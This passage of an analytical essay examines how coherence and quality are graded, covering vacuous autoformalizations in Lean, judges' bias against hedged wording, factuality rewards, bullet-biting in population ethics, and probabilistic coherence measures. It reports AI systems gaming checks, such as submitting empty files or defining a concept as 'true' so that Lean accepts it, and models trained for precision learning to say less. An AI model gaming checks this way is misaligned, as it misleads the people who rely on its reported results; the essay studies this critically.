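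In *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues show how to detect vacuity in a specification without a design to check it against. They call a specification inherently vacuous if some part of it could be replaced with anything at all without changing what the whole specification requires. For example, "if the system is busy, a grant eventually follows, and if it is not busy, a grant eventually follows" requires only that a grant eventually follows, so the mention of being busy adds nothing. They prove that a specification is inherently vacuous exactly when every system that satisfies it does so vacuously. To test one part, software looks for a case in which the specification is true but becomes false when that part is replaced. In their logic, this is no harder than checking a specification for contradictions.

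This version detects the edit that used "or". The person's view includes "the repugnant conclusion is false, and either benign addition is true or the repugnant conclusion is false". If we replace "benign addition is true" with "Paris is in Spain", the view rules out exactly what it did before.

But the test detects parts of a claim that contribute nothing, and a claim can be very weak without having any such parts. "At least one benign addition makes the world better" passes, although hardly anybody would deny it. Someone also has to translate the prose into a formula before the test can begin. A translator faced with "good in the relevant sense" must choose a sense that the writer never chose, and may give the claim more content than it had.

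### Formal statements that are trivially true

Mathematicians have been automating this kind of translation. In autoformalization, a language model rewrites an ordinary mathematical statement in a formal language such as Lean. Lean's software can then check that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement means what the original did. It therefore doesn't catch a translation that has made the statement empty, and empty statements are the easiest to prove.

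*Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a system that produced five formalizations in its first run, all of them empty files. They passed because an empty file contains no errors. After the developers required some content, the system defined the concept of a congruent number as simply "true". After the next fix, it produced a correct definition but left out the theorem.

Some empty claims are harder to spot. The extreme value theorem implies that for a continuous function on a closed interval, there is a point where the function is at least as high as at every other point. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives a formal version that puts "every point" before "there is a point", so that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as high. That is true of any function, because the second point can be the same as the first.

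Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Lean-GAP*, measured how common vacuous translations are. They had six systems translate 1,966 exercises from a graduate algebra textbook and used Claude Opus 4.7 to judge the output. It labelled 2.2% of GPT-5's translations vacuous, and 20.2% of those from a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. Known patterns of vacuity include a theorem whose conclusion is "true" and a statement of the form "this holds if and only if *answer*", where *answer* can stand for anything, much like an open term in philosophical prose.

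Lee and colleagues also tested Codex, a coding agent built on GPT-5 that retries until Lean accepts its output. Lean accepted at least part of the translation for 95.5% of the exercises, against 44.1% when GPT-5 had a single try. The share of faithful translations rose from 45.1% to 51.2%, but the share of vacuous ones roughly doubled, to 4.6%. Retrying until a checker accepts the output may therefore produce more faithful translations and more vacuous ones. The evidence is only suggestive, since nobody calibrated the judge against experts. The system prompt in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) instructs the model to leave a proof unfinished rather than weaken the claim to get it accepted.

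Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, use a test much like vacuity detection. After a system proves a statement, their software replaces the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and reruns the proof. If the proof still works, it did not depend on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other and therefore imply everything. This happened with a statement about the zeros of a Fresnel integral, a function used in optics. The source lists the zeros by absolute value, but the formal version assumed that all of them could be listed in order of their real parts, which is impossible. Every other method in the comparison accepted the statement.

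The method also raises many false alarms. On three other datasets, 21 of the 39 statements that the vacuity checks flagged turned out to be fine. Two of those datasets came without proofs, so the software could only look for statements that were suspiciously easy to prove, and some good statements are easy to prove.

Replacing the conclusion can also test arguments in prose. The four claims about population ethics validly imply that lying is always wrong, and also that it never is. If an argument remains valid with an unrelated sentence as its conclusion, its premises are inconsistent and don't support the original conclusion.

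### How judges treat hedged wording

If judges marked down hedged wording, they would penalize some of these edits. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from factual questions, where researchers can add a hedge to an answer without changing whether it is correct.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, which score answers during the training of language models. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. All five models scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at identifying it dropped by an average of 22.6%.

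*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found a similar bias in language models acting as judges, though larger models were less sensitive. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 marked 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers as correct in plain wording, but only 47.8% after the researchers added expressions of doubt. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the rate fell from 94.8% to 91.8%. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), Llama models gave low scores to tentative job interview answers such as "I try to take it constructively". Those answers were also short and general, which may explain part of the result.

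The evidence on human judges is mixed. In the 2024 study of model judges, people rated answers on correctness and did not mark them down for hedging. But *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that crowdworkers missed more factual errors when an answer sounded assertive. The tasks may explain the difference, since the question-answering part of the 2024 study supplied a reference answer, which left less room for tone to influence people.

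A well-placed hedge can help people reject wrong claims. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges to exactly the turns on which an AI assistant was wrong. People then accepted 34% of the wrong turns instead of 59%, and their acceptance of correct turns hardly changed. When the researchers placed hedges according to the assistant's own uncertainty, none of the differences were significant. Models' spontaneous hedges are not very informative either. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, but three-quarters of all wrong answers had no hedge. Ignoring hedges therefore loses a judge some information, and penalizing them encourages models to leave them out.

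Developers can also discourage hedging by accident. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), researchers trained a small Llama model with a penalty for long answers. Compared with no penalty, the strongest penalty raised the model's average stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84 and lowered its accuracy on open trivia questions from 56% to 41%. The study's explanation is that hedges make answers longer and reward models already favor confident ones.

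None of this protects much against vacuity, because a claim can lose its content without sounding tentative. "Without question, every truly beneficial addition makes the world better" sounds confident, so a judge who dislikes hedging has nothing to object to, but the word "truly" leaves as much open as "in the relevant sense" did.

Scores that count errors reward saying less. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained only for factual precision, the share of its claims that are correct, learns to give much shorter and less detailed answers. An answer with one correct fact scores 100%, the same as an answer with fifty, and is much easier to produce. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same evasive strategy. When training also rewarded the number of claims, the answers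 became longer but less accurate.

Chen and colleagues had more success with a reward that has three parts:

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μR

Here T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number that the evidence supports. R is 1 if a model judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ set the weights. The first part rewards precision and the second rewards detail. The third is needed because a model can be precise and detailed about the wrong subject. When someone asked an early version who Leon Wildes was, it said he is an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. With the full reward, the rate of false claims fell by 23.1 percentage points on average, and the answers contained 23% more correct facts.

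The formula has to give relevance enough weight. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined a reward of this kind that gave relevance little weight, and found that the score rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims. For every method that produced long answers, about two-fifths of those answers contained such filler. In philosophy the first two parts of the formula would be hard to compute, because no body of evidence settles which claims belong in F. If a grader simply counted claims, a writer could easily satisfy them by accurately reporting what Parfit and Huemer wrote, without committing to a view about Z.

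## Accepting absurd consequences

A person who won't lower their confidence or reword their claims can still remove the contradiction by accepting that Z is better than A. Other people respond to the same argument by rejecting one of its premises, and either response is logically consistent.

### Two readings of one argument

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. The saying that one philosopher's modus ponens is another's modus tollens refers to two ways of using such an argument. Someone who is sure of the premises can use it to establish the conclusion, which is modus ponens. Someone who is sure that the conclusion is false can use it to show that at least one premise is false, which is modus tollens.

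Any three of the four claims about population ethics together imply that the fourth is false. This gives four valid arguments, each leading to a different view.

| Claim given up | What the other three imply | What the holder of this view accepts |
|---|---|---|
| The repugnant conclusion is false | Z is better than A | Enough lives barely worth living can outweigh any number of excellent ones |
| Benign addition | A+ is not better than A | New people with worthwhile lives can fail to improve a world even though everyone already there gains |
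| Non-anti-egalitarianism | Z is not better than A+ | A higher total, a higher average and more equality can together fail to make a world better |
| Transitivity | A+ is better than A and Z is better than A+, but Z is not better than A | "Better than" does not put the three worlds in order |

People who hold these four views would disagree about many things, including whether a rich country should try to increase its population, but a checker that looks only for contradictions gives all four views full marks.

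Choosing between the readings means comparing how credible the denial of the conclusion is with how credible all the premises are together. G. E. Moore made this comparison in *Four Forms of Scepticism*, replying to an argument of Bertrand Russell's. He was more certain that he knew he was holding a pencil than that any one of Russell's four assumptions was true, let alone all four. For the repugnant conclusion, the credences in Grilo's small survey give neither reading much of an advantage. The median credences in the three principles were 0.855, 0.90 and 0.98. If the doubts about them are independent, the credence in all three together is the product, about 0.75. The median credence in the repugnant conclusion was 0.275, which leaves 0.725 for its denial.

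### From a joke verb to a joint statement

J. J. C. Smart was a utilitarian, so he thought the right act is the one with the best overall results. Critics asked him about a sheriff who can prevent deadly riots only by framing an innocent man. In *An Outline of a System of Utilitarian Ethics* (1973), Smart recalled that when utilitarianism conflicted with common moral judgments, his usual response had been "so much the worse for the common moral consciousness". He had been inclined to reject the practice of testing general principles against feelings about particular cases. But he also wrote that even in his most utilitarian moods he was unhappy that utilitarianism could require framing the man, and he hoped no such case would ever arise.

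Daniel Dennett turned Smart's name into a verb in *The Philosophical Lexicon*, a joke dictionary. To outsmart people is "to embrace the conclusion of one's opponent's reductio ad absurdum argument". A reductio refutes a view by deriving something absurd from it. In the sample sentence, the speaker boasts that he outsmarted his critics by agreeing that it is sometimes just to hang an innocent man. The joke is a little unfair to Smart, who had a reason for distrusting his critics' method and didn't like the result, but it fits someone who accepts the conclusion only to end the argument.

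Huemer's defence of the repugnant conclusion is more selective than Smart's response. He relies on moral intuitions in general, including to support the principles in his own argument, so he has to show that something is wrong with the intuition against this conclusion in particular.

Zuber and his co-authors deny that implying the repugnant conclusion is enough reason to reject a theory, and they want researchers in population ethics to stop treating its avoidance as their central goal. Under their proposal, a theorist can still count the conclusion against a theory, but has to compare it with the drawbacks of other theories.

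### Reasons to accept an absurd conclusion

One reason is that intuitions can be biased. People have difficulty picturing large numbers, and Huemer suggests that they also compare A with Z by asking which world they would rather live in. Anyone would choose a life at 100 over a life at 3, but that comparison leaves out the people in Z who would not exist in A. He also thinks people underrate lives barely worth living, perhaps because they imagine lives that aren't worth living.

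Small examples can separate these explanations. Comparing one person at level 100 with a hundred people at level 3 doesn't require imagining large numbers. If someone still finds Z worse, trouble with large numbers can't be the cause, although the other two biases might be. To explain away the intuition against Z, a bias must also distort it more than it distorts the intuitions behind the premises. Someone who can't imagine a life at level 3 is unlikely to find it easier to imagine the lives of the newcomers in A+, who are at level 1.

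People are good at finding bias in judgments they want to discard. Gibbard (2007), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, discusses the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that people mostly reason about morality like lawyers who already know which verdict they want. That would explain much of the loyalty to common-sense intuitions, but it would explain just as well why a utilitarian finds a bias behind every intuition that conflicts with utilitarianism.

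The second reason is that some conflicts force everybody to accept something counterintuitive. Gibbard gives an example about Russian roulette, which he credits to Richard Zeckhauser. Suppose someone forces you to play with a six-chamber pistol but lets you pay to remove one bullet. Most people would pay less if the pistol held four bullets than if it held only one.

Standard decision theory implies that, in Russian roulette with a six-chamber pistol, you should pay more to remove one of four bullets than to remove the only bullet. Playing with four bullets gives you a one-third chance of survival, the same as playing with three bullets and then, if you survive, with two (1/2 × 2/3). Paying to remove one of the four bullets raises that chance to one half. So does paying, if you survive the three-bullet game, to remove both bullets from the next one. You should therefore pay as much to remove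 one of four bullets as you would to empty a pistol that holds two, which is surely more than you would pay to empty a pistol that holds one.

We can calculate the gap if we assume that money is worthless to you once you are dead. Let being alive with all your money have a value of 1, and let the payment reduce that by c. With one bullet, paying is worthwhile if 1 − c is at least 5/6, so c can be up to 1/6. With four bullets, it is worthwhile if 1/2 × (1 − c) is at least 1/3, so c can be up to 1/3. The same payment has a lower expected cost in the four-bullet game because you may die even after paying, and then you would have had no use for the money.

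Anyone who keeps the common answer has to deny some step in this reasoning, and each step is also very plausible. Gibbard thinks that rejecting standard decision theory loses more intuitiveness than it gains. He grants that showing this would take a long argument and that experts disagree.

The roulette case and the impossibility theorems in population ethics show that we must accept some absurd consequence, but not which one, or that all of them are equally bad. "Every theory has absurd consequences" is a reason to compare theories, though people sometimes treat it as a reason not to.

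They could also try to do without a theory. *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?* asks why people who don't believe in moral facts independent of our attitudes shouldn't just do whatever seems most intuitive in each case. It describes two common answers as unsatisfying: that some people prefer their values to be consistent, and that inconsistent people can lose money by trading in circles. But following intuition case by case doesn't avoid the conflict here. Many people find A+ better than A, Z better than A+, and A better than Z, so their intuitions don't settle which to choose if they must choose among all three.

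The third reason is historical. In 1792 Thomas Taylor published *A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes*, a parody of Mary Wollstonecraft's argument for the rights of women. He suggested that if her reasoning were sound, animals would have rights too, which he expected readers to find absurd. A reader who agreed with him on both points would have applied modus tollens and rejected Wollstonecraft's conclusion. Many people now think that women and animals both have rights, so they would say the reader should have bitten the bullet.

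It is hard to know how far this generalizes. Immanuel Kant concluded in 1797 that it would be wrong to lie to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding, and most people still find that absurd. To estimate how strongly absurdity counts against a view, we would need to know what share of absurd-seeming conclusions later generations accepted. The familiar examples of moral progress include only conclusions that were accepted, so we can't use them to estimate that share.

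### Reasons to refuse

Theories depend on intuitions for support. Gibbard argues that people can't even make plans without trusting some of them. Someone who counts the chance of suffering as a reason against an act, with no further ground, is already relying on an intuition. People also have to give some weight to what they found obvious earlier, because nobody can rethink everything before each decision. He adds that this trust has to be limited, since strong intuitions conflict.

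Distrusting all moral intuitions therefore weakens the bullet-biter's own case. Someone who accepts that Z is better than A because moral intuitions are worthless also loses their reason to believe in benign addition. They need a reason to distrust the intuition against Z that doesn't apply equally to the principles.

Reflective equilibrium is also too easy to reach if people may revise their judgments without limit. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, point out that a person could then pick any theory and change every judgment to match it. They respond that revisions must not change the subject. For example, someone who denies that promises have any normative force hardly has a theory of promises.

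This limit rules out accepting only a few absurd consequences. A person who says that world Z is better than world A is still talking about which world is better. A person who ranks worlds with more suffering as better is arguably still talking about that too.

Beisbart and Brun don't rely on that limit alone. They also require support from background theories, such as a theory of when intuitions are reliable, and theoretical virtues such as simplicity and wide scope. The virtues block the opposite trick of listing all one's consistent judgments and calling the list a theory. Finally, some of the judgments that survive must have independent credibility, meaning some claim to belief that doesn't come from fitting the rest of the view. (A formal score can instead include a term for faithfulness to a person's starting judgments.)

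These requirements restrain a careful bullet-biter, but they can also permit very large revisions. Beisbart and Brun allow that a person might give up all their specific moral convictions because they are more committed to the idea that these came from prejudice and upbringing. Whether that is insight or outsmarting depends on the evidence about prejudice, and a coherence test doesn't cover that evidence.

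### Coherent eccentrics

In a 1999 essay, Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. His beliefs are accurate, his plans fit together, and he would endorse his aim on reflection. If coherence were enough to make a view reasonable, his would be. In later lectures, Gibbard says that his account of what moral claims mean allows any coherent answer about what is right, and that a wide range of answers are coherent. The account doesn't make those answers equally good, so choosing among them takes further moral argument.

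Sharon Street defends such characters in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She is a constructivist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) defines constructivism as the view that no truths about what we ought to do are independent of what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions. On Street's version, a person's reasons depend on what follows from that person's own values. She therefore bites a bullet herself by accepting that a perfectly coherent Caligula would have reason to torture people.

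Street defends accepting this partly on the grounds that readers rarely imagine the character in enough detail. Real people who enjoy cruelty also want friendship, safety or respect, so their own values usually give them reasons to stop. A Caligula with no such values would be more like an alien than a human tyrant, so our intuitions about human tyrants may be a poor guide to him. On her view, everyone else can also still condemn him and lock him up, because their reasons depend on their own values.

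The character in her title, a man described by Derek Parfit, shows why the details matter. He cares about his pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Suppose his preferences change at midnight, and on Tuesday he bitterly regrets the choice. According to the blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Street notes that his earlier and later selves would be at war, with the earlier ones plotting to make the Tuesday self suffer. His plans therefore conflict over the week, even though his preferences on Monday may be consistent.

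Filling in the details shows that some eccentrics who seem coherent are not. It doesn't help with Caligula, because Gibbard stipulated that his aims fit together. A reader's comment on the blog exapologist (2013) treats this case as a possible difficulty for Street, and notes that part of her reply asks people to set aside their linguistic intuitions. That request is reasonable if the only dispute is over how to use the word "reason". But many of her critics think Caligula is making a mistake, whatever we call it, and her reply gives them little reason to change their minds. Her reassurance about real people also may not extend to AI systems, since training a model to agree with itself can strengthen misbehaviour that is already stable.

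Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raise a similar objection to reflective equilibrium in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010). They imagine someone whose considered judgments include the claim that people are morally required to kill at random now and then. This person follows the method perfectly and still holds the claim at the end. Kelly and McGrath think the resulting belief is unreasonable, so they conclude that following the method perfectly isn't enough to make a belief reasonable.

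Rawls's filters for considered judgments don't solve the problem. They exclude judgments that a person makes while upset or without much confidence, but someone can calmly and confidently endorse random killing. A stricter filter could admit only judgments that people are justified in holding. Then most of the justification would happen before the method began, and we would still want to know what justified those judgments.

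Beisbart and Brun accept part of this objection. They agree that confidence in a judgment doesn't by itself make it credible, so they require independent credibility. They add that normal people are reasonably good at telling which of their judgments have it. Everyone except a sceptic about justification, they say, has to assume something similar, a point Kelly and McGrath also make. This separates Huemer, whose three principles look credible to almost everyone, from the person who believes in random killing. But the reply depends heavily on the word "normal", which gives little guidance when thoughtful people disagree, as they do about Z.

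### Counting the cost

If every view gives up something plausible, a grader could try to measure how much each one gives up. The easiest method is to count the claims each view rejects. The four views in the table above would then tie, because each rejects one.

The tie disappears if the list also includes the claim that a world where everyone is in torment doesn't improve when more tormented people join it. Ranking worlds by average well-being violates this claim, because adding ten people at −40 to ten people at −50 raises the average from −50 to −45. Since that ranking already violates benign addition, it now violates two claims, while ranking by total well-being violates only one.

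A defender of the average view can add the claim that ten people at 100 make a better world than ten people at −100 together with a thousand people at 3. The totals are 1,000 and 2,000, so the total view rejects that claim and the counts are equal again. Whoever draws up the list can decide which view wins by choosing which claims to include, or by splitting one claim into many. Transitivity, for example, can be listed as one principle or as a separate claim about each set of three worlds.

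Weighting each claim by confidence reduces the effect of trivial entries on the result. In this table, a view's score is the credence its holder previously had in the claim they reject, and lower scores are better. The first column uses the medians from Grilo's survey. The second describes someone who is much surer that the repugnant conclusion is false. The last describes the same person after Huemer persuaded them to halve the weight they give that judgment.

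| Claim given up | Survey medians | Surer that the conclusion is false | After halving that judgment's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The repugnant conclusion is false | 0.725 | 0.95 | 0.475 |
| Benign addition | 0.855 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| Non-anti-egalitarianism | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Transitivity | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Based on the survey medians, accepting the repugnant conclusion requires the least sacrifice of any option. For the surer person, rejecting benign addition requires the least, and accepting the conclusion falls to third. After the discount, accepting the conclusion ranks first again.

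The discount is meant to reflect independent evidence, but critics of benign addition can ask for one too. Perhaps people like the principle because they picture the newcomers as already waiting and hoping to exist. If we halve the weight of benign addition for the surer person and leave the other claims alone, the penalty for rejecting it falls to about 0.43, by far the lowest of any option. Someone has to judge which of these explanations of bias has better evidence. Psychologists could help, for instance by testing whether people's verdicts on Z change after they practise comparing large numbers.

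Adding up confidence can also mislead when views require rejecting different numbers of claims. Suppose a person can remove a contradiction by giving up either one judgment held with credence 0.95 or three held with credence 0.6 each. Adding credences favors giving up the single judgment, because 0.95 is less than 1.8. But if the person's doubts about the judgments are independent, the probability that the three are false and the firm one is true is 0.4³ × 0.95, or about 0.061. The probability of the reverse is 0.05 × 0.6³, or about 0.011. Giving up the three weak judgments is therefore more than five times as likely to be correct as giving up the firm one.

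The same method can be applied to the four claims. If the doubts behind the survey medians are independent, and exactly one claim is false, the probabilities are as follows:

- 56% that it is the denial of the repugnant conclusion
- 25% that it is benign addition
- 16% that it is non-anti-egalitarianism
- 3% that it is transitivity

Accepting the repugnant conclusion is still the option most likely to be right, but its odds are only slightly better than even. A person with these credences has reason to lean towards it, but not to hold it with the full confidence that people usually associate with biting a bullet.

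Independent support for a theory should also count. The total view gains some support if it also explains why saving five people is better than saving one, because that judgment doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of Z. It gains none from the verdict that Z is better than A if people accept that verdict only because the total view implies it, so a grader should not treat their willingness to bite that bullet as evidence for the theory.

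### Moral consistency in language models

Researchers who test language models for moral consistency face the same choice about what to count. *TrolleyBench* presents models with dilemmas, asks clarifying and contradictory follow-up questions, and scores the yes-or-no answers for contradictions and variability. It measures inconsistency using entropy, which is 0 when a model always gives the same answer. A model would therefore have no variability whether it always sacrificed one person to save five or always refused to.

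*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) examines whether models apply a single ethical framework coherently, and treats which framework they should adopt as a separate question. It considers consistency a core requirement of ethical reasoning in all the main traditions. Kantians want principles that apply to everyone, consequentialists want stable rankings of outcomes, and virtue ethicists want integrity of character. This is a useful test of whether a model can follow a framework, but a model could do very well on it by accepting every absurd implication of that framework.

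Stenseke and colleagues distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that, for each, inconsistency is sometimes both justified and desirable. In their view, models should be "reasonably" inconsistent, departing from consistency only for good reasons that they state openly. They argue that benchmarks that penalize every inconsistency are misguided and could be counterproductive. They favour an approach to alignment that accommodates several moral outlooks and examines how a model reaches its answers, and they sketch a benchmark based on this approach.

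Suppose a model endorses the three principles and also denies the repugnant conclusion. When a user points out the conflict, the model agrees that one of the four claims must be false, explains why each still seems plausible to it, and declines to choose. Counting contradictions would rank this model below one that accepted the conclusion for no reason. But the first model has described the problem accurately to the user, and may be better able to learn which claim is wrong.

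The exception could become another easy way to appear coherent. Language models can produce a plausible reason for almost any pair of answers, so a grader can't accept an inconsistency just because a reason comes with it. One test is to apply the reason to new cases. If a model says it may break a promise to one user because a life is at stake, it should say the same when a promise to another user conflicts with saving a life. If the model drops the reason when it becomes inconvenient, the reason was probably only an excuse for the original answer.

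## What probabilistic measures of coherence penalize

A careful hedger can pass any consistency check, and all four views about population ethics get full marks on a check for contradictions. Coherence also requires mutual support, which should be harder to fake, because a claim that rules nothing out can't make any other claim more likely. Since the late 1990s, philosophers have proposed several formulas for measuring mutual support. Some of them penalize vacuity and hedging fairly well, but they are much less effective against bullet-biting.

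### Four measures

For two claims, A and B, the measures are as follows.

- Shogenji's ratio is P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)). It is 1 when the claims are independent and higher when each makes the other more likely. It has no upper limit.
- Overlap, which Erik Olsson and David Glass both proposed in 2002, is P(A and B) / P(A or B). It goes from 0, when the claims cannot both be true, to 1, when they are true in exactly the same cases.
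- The Douven–Meijs measure is the average of P(A given B) − P(A) and P(B given A) − P(B). It is 0 for independent claims.
- Fitelson's measure is the average of the support that each claim gives the other. The support that B gives A is (P(B given A) − P(B given not A)) / (P(B given A) + P(B given not A)). The measure goes from −1 to 1, and it is also 0 for independent claims.

Glass (2005), in *Problems with Priors in Probabilistic Measures of Coherence*, discusses two pairs of reports about the winning number on a 100-number roulette wheel. In each pair, Joe makes the first report and Amy the second.

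| Reports | Shogenji | Overlap | Douven–Meijs | Fitelson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "49 or 50" and "50 or 51" | 25 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| "1 to 70" and "31 to 100" | 0.82 | 0.40 | −0.13 | −0.27 |

The broad reports overlap more, because they share 40 numbers out of 100, while the narrow ones share one out of three. But each broad report also makes the other less likely. Amy allows every number that Joe excludes, so if Joe is right, the chance that Amy is right falls from 70% to 57%. Glass describes overlap as a measure of agreement. He thinks Shogenji's and Fitelson's measures are better understood as measures of striking agreement, which also depends on how specific the claims are.

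Shogenji's ratio can be high for claims that rarely go together. In an example from Meijs's *Probabilistic Measures of Coherence*, a murderer lives in a city of ten million people, with 1,059 Japanese residents, 1,059 owners of samurai swords, and nine people in both groups. The claims "the murderer is Japanese" and "the murderer owns a samurai sword" get a ratio of about 80, although fewer than 1% of the Japanese residents own such a sword. If the murderer instead comes from a street of 100 people, with ten Japanese residents, ten sword owners, and nine people in both groups, the ratio falls to 9, while the Douven–Meijs measure rises from 0.008 to 0.8. Meijs finds the claims clearly more coherent in the second case, and most readers will probably agree.

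Nobody has settled which measure is best. Schippers (2014), in *Probabilistic measures of coherence*, shows that no measure can satisfy all of a small set of reasonable requirements, and *Why Coherence Matters* notes that the proposed measures may give fundamentally different results. In a psychological study described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Douven–Meijs measure was one of the two that came closest to people's own judgments.

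### Adding an escape clause

Suppose A and B each have a probability of 0.1, and the probability that both are true is 0.08. Someone then adds the same escape clause, Q, to both claims, weakening them to "A or Q" and "B or Q". Q has a probability of 0.8 and is independent of A and B.

"A or Q" is false only if A and Q are both false, so its probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82, and "B or Q" has the same probability. The probability that both weakened claims are true is 1 − 0.92 × 0.2 = 0.816, and the probability that at least one is true is 1 − 0.88 × 0.2 = 0.824. The table also gives results for weakening only B and for tautologies, which are claims true in every possible case.

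| Pair of claims | Shogenji | Overlap | Douven–Meijs | Fitelson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| "A or Q" and "B or Q" | 1.21 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| A and "B or Q" | 1.17 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Two tautologies | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and a tautology | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 |

Shogenji's ratio and the Douven–Meijs measure both penalize the escape clause heavily, while Fitelson's measure hardly changes. The overlap measure rewards the clause, and would do so for almost any Q, because each case that Q adds to "at least one is true" is also a case in which both weakened claims are true. The numerator of the overlap fraction therefore grows at least as much as the denominator.

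All four scores fall if the person weakens only one claim. Overlap therefore penalizes someone who adds a vague exception to one awkward principle and leaves the rest of their view precise, but rewards someone who adds the same exception to everything.

Fitelson's measure needs a special rule for claims that are certain, because the ordinary formula for two claims, A and B, includes the probability of B given that A is false, and a tautology is never false. Meijs points out that two reasonable requirements conflict here. Two tautologies are equivalent, which suggests the highest possible score, but neither makes the other more likely, which suggests a neutral one. Fitelson chose the highest score.

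His rule for pairing a tautology with an ordinary claim has changed. In the 2003 version, as Glass sets it out, neither supports the other, and the pair scores 0. *Coherence and probability* (Roche 2013) gives the corrected version, in which support is 1 whenever one claim entails the other. Every claim entails a tautology, so support is 1 in that direction and 0 in the other, and the pair scores the average, 0.5. A person can therefore get a positive score by pairing any opinion with "either it will rain tomorrow or it won't". Roche defends a different measure, the average of P(A given B) and P(B given A), partly because it gives definite scores to sets that contain impossible claims.

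Shogenji's ratio and the Douven–Meijs measure sometimes penalize a view undeservedly. Both depend only on probabilities, so they can lower a view's score for adding an exception that answers a genuine counterexample, just as they do for adding one that only avoids a contradiction.

### Lowering confidence or saying less

A careful hedger who treats unrelated claims as probabilistically independent scores 1 on Shogenji's ratio measure and 0 on the Douven–Meijs and Fitelson measures. These scores are neutral, so the hedger gets no credit for coherence.

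The system that answers 0.5 to everything does better, because its answers produce the same scores as if A and B were equivalent. Overlap and Fitelson's measure are both 1, the highest possible score, and Shogenji's ratio is 2. A grader who uses these measures should therefore first check that the credences are consistent.

With more than two claims, Shogenji's ratio becomes the probability that all of them are true divided by the product of their separate probabilities. Overlap becomes the probability that all are true divided by the probability that at least one is. The other two measures average over every way of comparing one group of claims with another that has no claims in common with it. Roche calculates that this takes 12 comparisons for three claims and 50 for four.

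The table applies this to the four claims about population ethics, assuming exactly one is false and each is equally likely to be the false one, so each has a probability of 0.75.

| Claims the person still asserts | Shogenji | Overlap | Douven–Meijs | Fitelson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0 | 0 | −0.26 | −0.53 |
| Any three | 0.59 | 0.25 | −0.15 | −0.31 |
| Any two | 0.89 | 0.50 | −0.08 | −0.20 |

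The four claims cannot all be true, so their overlap and Shogenji ratio are 0 whatever the credences are. Lowering one's credences from 0.9 to 0.75 therefore makes the credences consistent without making the claims coherent. Any three of the claims are consistent with each other but still score badly together, so the measures also detect a tension that a contradiction checker misses.

Every score can improve as the person says less, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proof that adding a claim can never raise the overlap score, so dropping one can never lower it. By contrast, a person can raise Shogenji's ratio by repeating themselves. A claim with a probability of 0.1 scores 10 if stated twice, 100 if stated three times, and 1,000 if stated four times.

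### Accepting an improbable consequence

Suppose a theory has a probability of 0.05. It entails an absurd claim, which has a probability of 0.06, and a platitude, which has a probability of 0.9. One person accepts the theory and the absurd claim, while another rejects the absurd claim and therefore the theory.

| What the person accepts | Probability that both are true | Shogenji | Overlap | Douven–Meijs | Fitelson |
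|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The theory and the absurd consequence | 0.05 | 16.7 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| The theory and the platitude | 0.05 | 1.11 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| That the theory and the absurd consequence are both false | 0.94 | 1.05 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.86 |

All four measures score the absurd consequence higher than the platitude. When a theory entails a consequence, Shogenji's ratio is 1 divided by the probability of the consequence, so a more absurd consequence always scores higher. Overlap is the probability of the theory divided by the probability of the consequence, which also rises as the consequence becomes less probable.

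The sensible idea behind this is that a scientific theory deserves more credit for a risky prediction that comes true than for a safe one. If someone found independent proof of the absurd consequence, the probability of the theory would rise from 0.05 to 0.83, whereas proof of the platitude would raise it only to 0.056. But the bullet-biter receives the high score without independent proof. They accept the consequence because the theory entails it.

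The last row is more worrying. Three of the four measures give a higher score to accepting the theory and its absurd consequence than to rejecting both, although the first view has a 5% chance of being true and the second has a 94% chance. Only overlap scores the bullet-biting view lower, and it is also the measure that an escape clause can most easily inflate.

### Whose probabilities?

These scores depend on whose probabilities are used. Meijs and Roche both stress that the same claims can be coherent on one set of probabilities and incoherent on another. For example, "the card is a heart" and "the card is red" have an overlap of 0.5 for an ordinary deck and 1 for a deck in which every red card is a heart.

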